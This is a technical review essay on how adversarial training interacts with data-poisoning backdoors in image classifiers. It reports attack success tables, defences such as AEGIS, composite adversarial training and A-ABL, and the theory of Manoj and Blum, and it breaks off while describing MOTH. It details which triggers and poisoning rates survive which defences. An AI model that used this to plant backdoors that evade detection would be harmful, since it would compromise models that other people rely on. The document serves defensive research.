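Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor planted through poisoned data, although on clean data it makes the smallest triggers larger. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, poisoned three image datasets and trained one network normally and one adversarially on each. The planted trigger worked far more often in the adversarially trained networks. The effect is large and appears in many settings, but the evidence comes from clean-label poisoning. When the poisoned examples were mislabelled, other researchers found little change or a weaker backdoor.

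### The clean-label experiments

Weng and colleagues used MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They pasted a sticker into the bottom right corner of some pictures of the target class and left the labels correct. The sticker measured 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they did not distort the pictures to make the trigger easier to learn, because the distortions might have interfered with adversarial training. They adversarially trained the models using projected gradient descent (PGD) with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

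The stated poisoning rate was 5% of the training set, which is half of the target class on CIFAR-10. That rate can't be literally true of ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images and half of one class would be about 0.05%.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
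| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The low figures for normal training on MNIST and ImageNet fit Turner and colleagues' finding that simple clean-label poison barely works, but adversarial training made the same poison usable as an attack.

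Weng and colleagues then made the attack harder to notice by shrinking the sticker, placing it in a random corner or poisoning fewer pictures. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after normal training and then after adversarial training.

| Version of the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker of 2 × 2 (ImageNet 14 × 14) | 15.0% → 62.5% | 47.1% → 99.9% | 3.2% → 49.6% |
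| Sticker of 1 × 1 (ImageNet 7 × 7) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| 2.5% poisoning | 11.4% → 58.0% | 30.8% → 95.4% | 1.6% → 46.6% |
| 1% poisoning | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |

Altering a single pixel was enough to change how the adversarially trained network classified most CIFAR-10 images. The largest gap on that dataset came at 1% poisoning, or a tenth of the target class. The low rate matters because poisoning half of a class is hard to do unnoticed. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer called poisoning half of a class "not very realistic" but accepted that the results at lower rates supported the conclusion.

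In their supplement, Weng and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in each layer, switched to an L2 budget and varied the strength of PGD. Attack success was always higher after adversarial training than after normal training. Weaker adversarial training had a smaller effect. When they replaced PGD with FGSM, an attack that takes one gradient step instead of several, attack success reached 44.7% on MNIST, 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.8% on ImageNet. Halving the MNIST budget to 0.15 reduced attack success from 67.2% to 37.7%.

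Weng and colleagues found the same trend with a certified defence, interval bound propagation (IBP). Unlike PGD, which can miss harmful perturbations, IBP computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on every value inside the network for all inputs within the budget. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. On MNIST, IBP gave this guarantee for 84.1% of test images, yet attack success rose from 36.3% with normal training to 92.4% with IBP. The sticker exceeds the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeded 99.9% of the time in the normal network, so they lowered the poisoning rate to 0.5%. At that rate, attack success rose from 81.8% to 100% with IBP. The normal network in that test was of a different type from the ResNet-32 in the tables above, where attack success reached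 only 15.2% at twice the poisoning rate, so the type of network can evidently matter as much as the training method.

Two further results suggest that "trade-off" is too strong a word. Weng and colleagues added denoising layers, which smooth the network's internal feature maps. On CIFAR-10, the layers alone raised attack success from 64.1% to 99.6% while robust accuracy stayed at zero. On MNIST, denoising layers combined with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% and an attack success rate of 20.8%, close to the normal network's 17.2%. So a large rise in either robustness or vulnerability to backdoors need not come with a large rise in the other. Weng and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much weight these exceptions deserve.

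### Why a trigger might become easier to learn

Weng and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing brittle features from robust ones. A brittle feature predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. PGD applies such perturbations to the training pictures, so a network under adversarial training has to rely on robust features, which survive them. A sticker is robust because the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 can only darken a white pixel from 255 to 247 and lighten a black one from 0 to 8, which leaves the two easy to tell apart. The sticker is also an excellent predictor of the label, because it appears only in pictures of the target class.

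The distortions that Turner and colleagues added to the poisoned bird pictures had a similar effect, but the attacker had to compute them. Adversarial training computes new distortions for every picture on each pass through the data, so the attacker doesn't have to.

There is little direct evidence for the explanation that adversarial training raises attack success by making the network rely on higher-level features. Weng and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the network's prediction, for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet picture. The adversarially trained network's maps followed recognisable shapes, unlike the normal network's. This fits the explanation, but two pictures can't show that reliance on higher-level features causes the rise in attack success. A NeurIPS reviewer made the same complaint after reading the rebuttal and asked for a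 more formal analysis, even if only for a linear approximation. Another reviewer found the intuition clear in hindsight and judged the effect real, but thought its source needed further study.

Weng and colleagues also report an apparent exception. Their channel trigger sets only the blue values in a small region to zero. They regard this as a non-robust, pixel-level feature, so by their account adversarial training should have made models rely on it less. Instead, attack success rose from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet.

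The exception is less damaging if "robust" means robust to the training perturbations, regardless of what people notice. Unless the region already has little blue, setting its blue values to zero changes them by much more than 8 steps out of 255, so PGD can't undo the change. On this reading, the channel trigger is a robust feature that looks subtle to people. If this reading is right, a trigger faint enough for PGD to erase or imitate should become weaker under adversarial training.

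### Mislabelled poison and faint triggers

Work on dirty-label poisoning provides a check on that prediction. In *AEGIS*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) added a trigger to 1% of the training pictures in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and relabelled those pictures as class 7. The trigger was one square in a corner or two smaller squares in opposite corners, and covered less than 1% of the picture. They trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. The attack succeeded on an average of 96.4% of triggered test images, and clean accuracy averaged 93.8%, compared with 93.96% for networks trained on clean data.

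This shows that adversarial training does not stop a network from learning a visible trigger, but the paper gives no attack success rates for normally trained networks. A later, longer version, *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models*, reports these rates and adds two nearly invisible triggers that cover the whole image, with 30% of the images poisoned. One is a fixed pattern, while the attacker computes the other from a model and sample images.

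| Trigger | CIFAR-10, normal → adversarial | Average of three datasets, normal → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 99.1% → 82.6% | 98.9% → 92.9% |
| Two squares | 100.0% → 99.9% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Faint fixed pattern | 99.0% → 21.1% | 60.4% → 30.7% |
| Faint computed pattern | 53.0% → 22.7% | 44.3% → 47.9% |

Across all four triggers, the average attack success rate was 75.9% after normal training and 67.8% after adversarial training. Attack success hardly changed for the visible squares, apart from the single square on CIFAR-10. This is expected, because when a picture of a cat is labelled "bird", nothing in the cat supports the label. Even a normally trained network therefore has to learn the trigger, and attack success has almost no room to rise.

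The faint fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 is the best support for the prediction, since adversarial training cut its success from 99% to 21%. But the computed pattern's success on MNIST rose from 25.3% to 59.9%, so faintness alone does not determine the outcome. Soremekun and colleagues don't report the L2 norm of the faint patterns, which would show whether they fit inside the budget.

Adversarial training can even block a visible trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) tested an attack on MNIST digits with an "X" as the trigger and 0 as the target label. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack always succeeded after normal training and never after PGD training. Even at the highest poisoning rate, it succeeded only 5% of the time after PGD training. At 5% poisoning, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of its training data, against 2% without poison, so it seems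 not to have learned most of the wrongly labelled digits. Soremekun and colleagues' square triggers succeeded almost every time on MNIST, but their L2 budget of 0.5 was small. A budget of 0.3 per pixel, which Weng and colleagues used on MNIST, allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 8.4. Critics of Weng and colleagues' conclusion therefore argue that the outcome depends on the budget and type of perturbation.

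*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several studies, including Weng and colleagues', as finding that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make models more vulnerable to backdoors. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, suggested in the NeurIPS meta-review of Weng and colleagues' paper (2020), that robust models rely on different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class label. This accounts for the clean-label results without implying that every gain in robustness reduces resistance to backdoors.

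### Longer distances and a stronger backdoor in one network

Tao, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training on clean data lengthened class distances, which is consistent with Weng and colleagues' results on poisoned data. In clean data, stickers aren't associated with any label, so a trigger that turns turtles into birds has to imitate something the network already treats as evidence for a bird. Adversarial training removes the evidence that is easiest to imitate. In poisoned data, the sticker is evidence for a bird. It is small and remains detectable under the perturbations, and the network has fewer other features to rely on.

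Planted triggers can accordingly be smaller than natural ones. In Tao, Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet20, the average natural trigger was equivalent to at least 70 fully overwritten pixels. In Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-32, a planted sticker covering nine pixels worked on 99.9% of test images. The sticker therefore shortens the distances into the target class. The distances between the other classes could still be long in that network, but Weng and colleagues did not measure them.

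A developer could easily miss a backdoor in an adversarially trained network. In the networks Soremekun and colleagues trained this way, neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy would have revealed it. Robust accuracy averaged 86.1% with a visible backdoor and 86.4% without one.

### Effects on other backdoor defences

Weng and colleagues tested two defences that try to filter poisoned pictures out of the training data by examining the activations of a network trained on that data. Spectral signatures removes the pictures of the target class whose activations lie furthest from the average. Activation clustering splits the class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. The detection rate is the share of removed pictures that were poisoned.

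| CIFAR-10, poisoning rate | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, dirty-label poison and normal training | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures, clean-label poison and adversarial training | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering, dirty-label poison and normal training | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Activation clustering, clean-label poison and adversarial training | 48.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |

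For the clean-label poison, these rates are no better than chance. At 5% poisoning, half of the target class carries the sticker, so about 50% of the pictures removed from that class at random would be poisoned. At the two lower poisoning rates, the figures would be about 10% and 5%. After filtering at 5% poisoning, the attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time.

The comparison changes the type of poison as well as the training method, since the normally trained networks faced mislabelled poison and the adversarially trained ones faced correctly labelled (clean-label) poison. A bird with a sticker resembles other birds more than a cat labelled "bird" does, so the filters might have failed on the clean-label poison whatever the training method. Weng and colleagues do not report results for clean-label poison with normal training.

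On ImageNet, activation clustering reduced the attack's success rate against the adversarially trained network from 65.4% to 11.9%, but the network then recognised only 8% of clean pictures of the target class, down from 38%. Only 47.8% of the pictures that the filter removed were poisoned, and Weng and colleagues suspect that it removed so many genuine examples of the target class that the network rarely predicted that class.

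Removing the backdoor after training worked better. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger from the finished network, then trained it further on pictures of all classes with that trigger added, to stop it from predicting the target class. Backdoors triggered by a plain sticker were easy to remove in every case. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 99.7% to 39.3% in the normal network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it fell from 96.3% to 39.8% and from 49.7% to 4.0%, respectively. The pattern recovered from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real watermark, which would explain the better removal. Again, the normal networks had dirty-label poison and the others clean-label poison, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

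Soremekun and colleagues had worse results with Neural Cleanse, but they used it to detect a backdoor rather than remove one. They tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a planted square, and in 14 runs with different settings the method never flagged the trigger for the target class as abnormally small. However, they altered 100 pictures by PGD with a preset budget and measured the average change, whereas the original method searches for the smallest mask that works. A preset budget tends to even out the sizes across classes, so their adaptation may partly explain the failure.

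Their own detector, AEGIS, relies on a property of adversarially trained networks. Altering a picture step by step to raise the probability that such a network assigns to a class makes the picture start to look like that class to a person. If the network is backdoored, some of the altered pictures acquire the trigger instead.

1. For each class, take 500 random training pictures and alter each one to maximise the probability of that class.
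2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for these altered pictures and for genuine training pictures of the class.
3. Compress the activations to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together.
4. Count the clusters. A clean class should give two, one for the genuine pictures and one for the altered ones. More than two suggests a backdoor, because the altered pictures have split into normal and triggered versions.

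AEGIS flagged 11 of 12 backdoored networks, including all six with visible triggers, and none of the three clean ones. It identified the right target class in four of the six networks with faint triggers, and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the other classes in those networks. It found nothing in a normally trained network with a planted square trigger.

The altered pictures also support the robust-feature explanation better than the saliency maps do, because they show that an adversarially trained network can treat the trigger as another form of the class, alongside its real appearance. AEGIS needs the network's weights and clean training data. Soremekun and colleagues also concede that an attacker who controls the training could make triggered pictures produce the same activations as clean ones, which might remove the extra cluster.

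## The view that adversarial training works when its perturbations match the trigger

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that adversarial training can keep a planted backdoor out of a network, provided that the perturbations used in training disrupt the trigger. Weng and colleagues had mainly tested small changes to pixel values against patch triggers. Gao and colleagues say this earlier finding is incomplete because it ignored the effects of the perturbation budget. Later work supports their argument for most standard triggers, but at least one trigger survives the training that should remove it.

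### Warping pictures and changing pixel values

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), using four types of perturbation. L-infinity and L2 perturbations change pixel values within a set limit. Spatial perturbations move pixels, warping the picture slightly in whatever way raises the loss most. Perceptual perturbations can take any form that barely changes the internal activations of a network used as a proxy for human vision.

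The experiments used two backdoors with patch triggers and two with whole-image triggers. The patches were a 3 × 3 checkerboard on correctly labelled pictures and a pattern in all four corners, planted with Turner and colleagues' label-consistent method. The whole-image triggers were WaNet, which smoothly warps the image, and a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into it.

L-infinity training at lower budgets made the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found. Attack success rose with the budget, was 100% at 12/255, and fell to nearly zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was down to about 70%. Spatial training with the smallest budget tested, 0.025, reduced attack success to 3.03% and kept clean accuracy at 84.21%.

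The pattern reversed for the blend trigger. L-infinity training at 4/255 reduced attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial training did not remove the backdoor even at four times its smallest budget. Training with any of the perturbations easily suppressed WaNet.

Computing worst-case perturbations is slow, so Gao and colleagues also tried random ones, which cost almost nothing.

| Trigger | Perturbation in training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
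|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | None | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Checkerboard | Worst-case warp, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard | Random warp, 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Checkerboard | Random warp, 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Blend | None | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blend | Worst-case value changes, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blend | Random noise, 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blend | Random noise, 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

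At similar clean accuracy, random perturbations left the backdoor working about half the time. The checkerboard trigger's 100% success rate without any defence is odd, because Gao and colleagues report that the rate rose as the L-infinity budget grew, and it could not have risen from 100%. Those rows may come from networks trained on mislabelled poisoned examples.

Gao and colleagues' 2023 journal version covers more attacks and shows the limits of matching perturbations. Spatial training at 0.075 worked against mislabelled checkerboards at most poisoning rates, but not at 10%. L-infinity training at 8/255 almost removed blended triggers with an α of up to 0.15 and greatly weakened one with an α of 0.2. Faint stripes were harder to remove than the standard blend and required an L-infinity budget of 12/255, which reduced clean accuracy to about 78%. The same division between patch and whole-image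 triggers appeared on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

### Why a small warp breaks a patch and leaves a blend intact

Gao and colleagues conjecture that warping distorts the patch, so that the network has no stable pattern to associate with the target class. Their sample pictures show badly distorted patches, and a rough calculation suggests why a budget of only 0.025 is enough. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as is common in image-warping software, this budget allows a shift of 0.4 pixels on CIFAR-10. Shifting a picture by a fraction of a pixel mixes neighbouring values. In a black-and-white checkerboard with one-pixel squares, a sideways shift of 0.4 pixels makes black squares 40% white and white squares 60% white, which cuts the contrast to a fifth. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 would leave 94% of the contrast.

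A blended cartoon consists mostly of large, smooth shapes, which look the same after a shift of less than a pixel. But blending changes each pixel value only a little, so an L-infinity perturbation can cancel part of the blend across the whole picture. With the standard α of 0.1, no value changes by more than 25.5 out of 255, and most change by less because the amount is proportional to the difference between the cartoon and the original picture.

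Cancellation alone can't explain why a budget of 4/255 was enough, since parts of the blend exceed it about sixfold. Adversarial training probably also weakens the network's association between the cartoon and the target class. Once that association begins to form, the quickest way to raise the loss on a clean picture is to add a faint version of the cartoon, so PGD tends to find that perturbation. The network then trains on the result with its correct label. PGD can't produce a useful faint version of a high-contrast patch, because a patch faint enough for the budget looks little like the real one.

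This account doesn't explain why the checkerboard backdoor collapses at 16/255. A perturbation of that size still leaves 87% of the checkerboard's contrast, so the trigger should remain easy to recognise. Gao and colleagues say only that a large enough budget mitigates the backdoor. Perhaps training with such large perturbations changes what the network can learn at all, as the low clean accuracy suggests.

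### Training against both kinds of trigger

A defender usually doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two perturbations in composite adversarial training. The procedure for each batch in the journal version is as follows.

1. Find the warp within the spatial budget that most raises the loss, and mix it with a random warp.
2. Starting from the warped picture, find the worst L-infinity perturbation and mix it with random noise.
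3. Train the network on the result, keeping the label that came with the picture.

The random component is meant to recover some accuracy. With 10% random perturbation, clean accuracy rose by one or two percentage points and attack success hardly changed, but with 40% the defence mostly stopped working.

The 2022 version used no random component and had budgets of 2/255 and 0.025. This time the checkerboard poison was mislabelled on CIFAR-10. Each cell below shows the result without a defence, followed by the result with composite training.

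| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 3 × 3 | 100.00% → 2.60% | 99.72% → 1.61% |
| Checkerboard, 2 × 2 | 100.00% → 1.83% | 99.65% → 0.57% |
| Random patch, 2 × 2 | 98.54% → 1.40% | 96.45% → 0.46% |
| Label-consistent, four corners | 88.64% → 0.18% | 98.71% → 0.04% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | 98.47% → 3.74% | 94.45% → 6.69% |
| Blend, random noise | 100.00% → 5.48% | 99.91% → 22.88% |
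| WaNet | 95.04% → 1.82% | 96.03% → 5.94% |
| Average attack success | 97.24% → 2.44% | 97.85% → 5.46% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.41% → 81.60% | 75.89% → 56.18% |

Both parts of the method were necessary. Spatial training alone reduced the success rate of the blended triggers only to about 80%, and L-infinity training alone did not stop the checkerboard trigger. Combining L-infinity with perceptual perturbations also failed against patches, since neither kind of perturbation breaks up a patch's shape.

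Composite training's clearest weakness is against the random-noise blend on CIFAR-100. Anti-backdoor learning, which identifies suspicious examples early in training and then makes the network unlearn them, reduced that attack's success rate to 0.08% with slightly higher clean accuracy. But it left the 2 × 2 checkerboard on CIFAR-10 with a success rate of 98.83%. Composite training was the more consistent defence, though it did not always perform best.

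In the journal version, the faint stripes remained the exception on CIFAR-10, with attack success above 10% even with both budgets doubled. Composite training also did not fully suppress the checkerboard when attackers poisoned 5% or 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues consider such high rates unrealistic. That is reasonable for data collected from the open web, but many backdoor papers use 10% as their standard setting.

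### Removing the examples that resist perturbation

A defender can remove the examples that L-infinity training handles badly instead of adding a second perturbation. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) do this with A-ABL, a method that needs no clean data.

1. Train a network normally on all the data for 20 epochs, so that it learns any backdoor along with the ordinary classes.
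2. Perturb every training picture for five gradient steps within an L-infinity budget of 2/255, trying to change the network's prediction.
3. Measure the loss on each perturbed picture. The losses form two clusters, and a standard thresholding method finds the dividing line.
4. Discard the pictures whose loss stayed low, meaning that the perturbation failed to change the prediction.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures, using ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8/255.

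The filter catches patch triggers because small perturbations easily change a normally trained network's predictions on clean images but can't override the effect of a patch. Whole-image triggers are more fragile, so their poisoned examples look as vulnerable as clean ones and pass the filter, but adversarial training can deal with them.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the data, except in the label-consistent attack, where they poisoned half of the target class. In the table, IAB uses a striped trigger and SSBA uses an almost invisible one, and both triggers vary from image to image. The last three columns give attack success rates.

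| Trigger | Poisoning rate after filtering | Adversarial training, no filter | Filter, then normal training | Filter, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13% | 100.00% | 4.53% | 1.26% |
| Trojan patch | 0.06% | 100.00% | 1.56% | 1.44% |
| Label-consistent | 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.63% | 0.59% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 99.83% | 99.93% | 6.88% |
| Blend | 10.04% | 3.37% | 99.95% | 2.59% |
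| SSBA | 10.49% | 7.57% | 100.00% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 3.61% | 98.60% | 3.31% |

The results for adversarial training without a filter independently confirm half of Gao and colleagues' finding. L-infinity training at 8/255 nearly eliminated the blend and warp backdoors but did nothing against patches. The filter alone showed almost the opposite pattern.

Results on the IAB attack show why A-ABL trains adversarially even after filtering succeeds. Only 0.32% of the remaining images carried the trigger, yet a normally trained network learned it almost perfectly. Adversarial training on the same images reduced attack success to 6.88%. Zhao and Wressnegger find that adversarial training works better when few examples are poisoned, even against patch triggers. Weng and colleagues' sticker trigger still usually worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, but their poisoned examples were correctly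 labelled, which may explain the difference.

A-ABL also worked on German traffic signs and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Attacks succeeded on average 1.29% of the time on the traffic signs and 1.83% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 55.35% and 58.21% for adversarial training alone. On all three datasets, A-ABL's clean accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of adversarial training.

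However, the filter can discard many clean images. It kept only 49% of an unpoisoned traffic-sign dataset, presumably because many signs are distinctive enough to resist a small perturbation. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but it might fall further on a less repetitive dataset. A-ABL also performed worse when Zhao and Wressnegger doubled the poisoning rate to 20%. WaNet adds two altered but correctly labelled images for every poisoned one, so 60% of the data was altered. WaNet's attack success rate rose to 14.28%, and clean accuracy dropped to 72.17%.

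### Simulating the attack during training

A defender can also match an attack's perturbations by running the attack during training. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) generate poisoned examples for each training batch and teach the network to resist them. They mainly studied attacks without a trigger, in which the attacker alters training pictures so that the finished network misclassifies one particular, unaltered picture.

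1. Randomly assign most of the pictures, usually 75%, to act as poison and the rest to act as the attacker's targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Run a known poisoning attack for a few steps. It alters the poison within a budget so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train the network on the altered poison and the targets, all with their original labels.

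Geiping and colleagues' strongest attack, gradient matching, poisons pictures so that training on them changes the network's weights much as training on the target with the wrong label would. It succeeded in 90% of trials against undefended networks and in none of 20 against defended ones. The test was demanding because the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence.

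One of the attacks tested, the hidden trigger backdoor, does use a patch, but the training pictures contain only faint changes, and the patch doesn't appear until the attacker uses it. The attack succeeded 55.59% of the time without a defence, 24.78% when the defender simulated the same attack during training, and 3.32% when the defender simulated gradient matching instead. Simulating a strong attack can therefore protect better than simulating the exact attack used.

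The match between perturbation and trigger mattered more for visible patches. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 pixel patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, all from the target class. The patch was either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo. They pasted other patches into pictures during training instead of using simulated poison.

| Patches pasted in during training | Attack success, noise patch | Attack success, logo |
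|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% |
| Random noise | 29.77% | 66.06% |
| Optimised to be as harmful as possible | 62.70% | 79.86% |
| Cut from other training pictures | 25.80% | 25.62% |

Training on noise helped against noise triggers but did little against the logo trigger. Training on pieces of real pictures helped against both and lowered clean accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Training on optimised patches took six hours instead of about 17 minutes and barely helped. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the worst patch, which is harder than finding the worst small change in pixel values. The advantage Gao and colleagues found for worst-case perturbations therefore depends on using a type of perturbation that gradient steps can optimise well.

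Pasting in pieces of other pictures is nearly the same as CutMix, an existing technique for improving accuracy. In the journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues found that CutMix weakened backdoors from correctly labelled poison, but its results were far from satisfactory when the poison was mislabelled. The pasting method takes little computation, but it may therefore protect against a narrower range of attacks.

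### Attackers who know about the defence

Standard triggers can make a defence look better than it is, because nobody designed them to survive it. Gao and colleagues tried to design an attack against adversarial training. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures of the target class, choosing them so that a network trained adversarially on those pictures will respond to a trigger that was not in its training data.

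With changes of up to 16/255 on 1% of the data, the attack succeeded 48.68% of the time after normal training but only 2.49% after L-infinity training at 8/255. It was only moderately effective even without a defence, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation was too difficult to solve well. They did not report testing the attack against composite training. The result therefore shows that this attack was too weak, and a better one might succeed.

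*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a more recent attack, Grond, whose trigger is itself a type of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training substantially raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures, but it did not lower Grond's attack success rate.

Grond is a serious exception, because L-infinity training should handle its type of trigger best. Soremekun and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem on MNIST, where the success of their faint computed pattern rose. A computed trigger may be harder to remove because it can imitate features that the network needs to recognise the target class, whereas a cartoon of Hello Kitty is unrelated to that class. Zhao and Wressnegger tested seven attacks, but Grond was not one of them. A-ABL's filter might catch Grond's examples if they also resist small perturbations.

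### What can be proved when the budget covers the poison

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove a guarantee for a related attack. In delusive poisoning, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training pictures to reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Suppose the attacker has moved each picture x to x̂, at a distance of at most ε. The original then lies within ε of the altered version, so an adversarial search around x̂ covers it:

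L(x, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x̂ + δ, y)

The average adversarial loss on the poisoned images is an upper bound on the average ordinary loss on the originals. Reducing the adversarial loss therefore limits the ordinary loss, even if the defender doesn't know which images the attacker altered.

The guarantee concerns accuracy on clean pictures, but the same reasoning extends to triggered ones. If the trigger moves a test picture by at most η, the triggered picture lies within ε + η of x̂, so adversarial training with that larger budget also bounds the loss on triggered pictures. This holds only if the labels are correct and the trigger is faint, so it covers neither mislabelled poison nor a high-contrast patch. The bound is also loose in practice. At a budget of 8/255, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still fail on about half of all pictures, so a backdoor could still work on many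 of them.

For mislabelled poison, Manoj and Blum (2021) developed a theory in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They ask how much a learner can memorise without affecting its performance on normal data. The memorisation capacity of a learning problem is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every way of assigning a label bᵢ to each set, some available classifier ĥ satisfies

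ĥ(x) = bᵢ for all x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1

Here h* is the true classifier, and the probability is taken over normal data. The sets must therefore consist of inputs that practically never occur in normal data, such as images with a trigger.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. The proof assumes two classes, a learner that minimises training error and a trigger that leaves the true class unchanged. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not depend on the size of the clean dataset, so they can be a tiny fraction of a large dataset.

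The capacity comes from directions that normal data don't use. Suppose every normal input has two coordinates, where the first is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the second is always 0. The classifier computes x₁ + w·x₂ and classifies by the sign. The weight w has no effect on normal data, so the attacker can choose it. Adding training examples at (−1, 1) with the label "+" forces w above 1, and setting the second coordinate to 1 then makes the classifier label any negative example positive. Images have many such unused directions, and Manoj and Blum show that with enough of them even a random direction works as a trigger. If normal data fill a convex region in every direction, a linear classifier has no spare capacity and can't acquire a backdoor.

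Adversarial training can remove this freedom, but only if its budget covers the trigger. If training may shift the second coordinate by up to 1, it can move the clean input (−1, 0) to (−1, 1), where the label must still be "−". The poisoned example is labelled "+" at the same point, so no classifier can fit both. With a budget of 0.1, the two don't conflict. A weight of 2 still classifies the clean and poisoned examples as labelled after every permitted change, so the backdoor remains. A patch under L-infinity training resembles this second case.

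The conflict also offers a way to detect poison, since a contaminated dataset prevents the adversarial training loss from getting close to zero. Manoj and Blum prove that a learner can always either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the data as corrupted, under these assumptions:

- The learner knows the set of changes the attacker may use, and none of them alters the true class.
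- The learner can find the worst change in that set for every example and minimise the resulting loss exactly.
- The true classifier is among those the learner can choose.
- The classifiers are simple enough, in a technical sense, that a low loss on the available data implies a low loss on new data.

Manoj and Blum note that standard arguments of this last kind don't explain how neural networks generalise, so their theorem doesn't automatically apply to these networks. PGD also only approximates the worst change. Their MNIST results nevertheless matched the theory. The "X" trigger changed pixel values by at most 0.3, which was also the limit used in training, and this explains why adversarial training blocked it even though it was visible. The attack failed in the same way for all ten target classes.

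The warning sign also appeared. With 0 as the target class, the network failed on 9% of training examples under attack when the data were clean, 13% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 24% at 15%, and 41% at 30%. A developer who knew that clean digits should give about 9% would notice a problem at the higher rates. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already fails on many clean pictures, so an increase of a few percentage points would be much harder to attribute to poison. If the trigger lies outside the perturbation budget, the loss may not rise at all.

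## How far trigger size can be pushed and what sets the limit

Adversarial training might leave triggers smaller than they could be because it trains on the wrong kind of change, or because some classes are too similar for the triggers between them to grow further. Tao, Liu and colleagues tested this by training adversarially trained networks further on inverted triggers. If class similarity had already set the limit, the distances between classes should not have increased. They increased in all nine networks, by 53% on average, and clean accuracy hardly fell. Class similarity does limit some distances, but nobody has calculated the largest possible distance for a real network.

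### Hardening a pair of classes from both sides

Tao, Liu and colleagues call their method of class-distance hardening MOTH, short for model orthogonalization. Its goal is an accurate classifier with the largest possible sum of distances over all ordered pairs of classes. That sum can't simply go into the loss function, because each distance requires a search of its own. MOTH instead starts from a trained network and repeats these steps:

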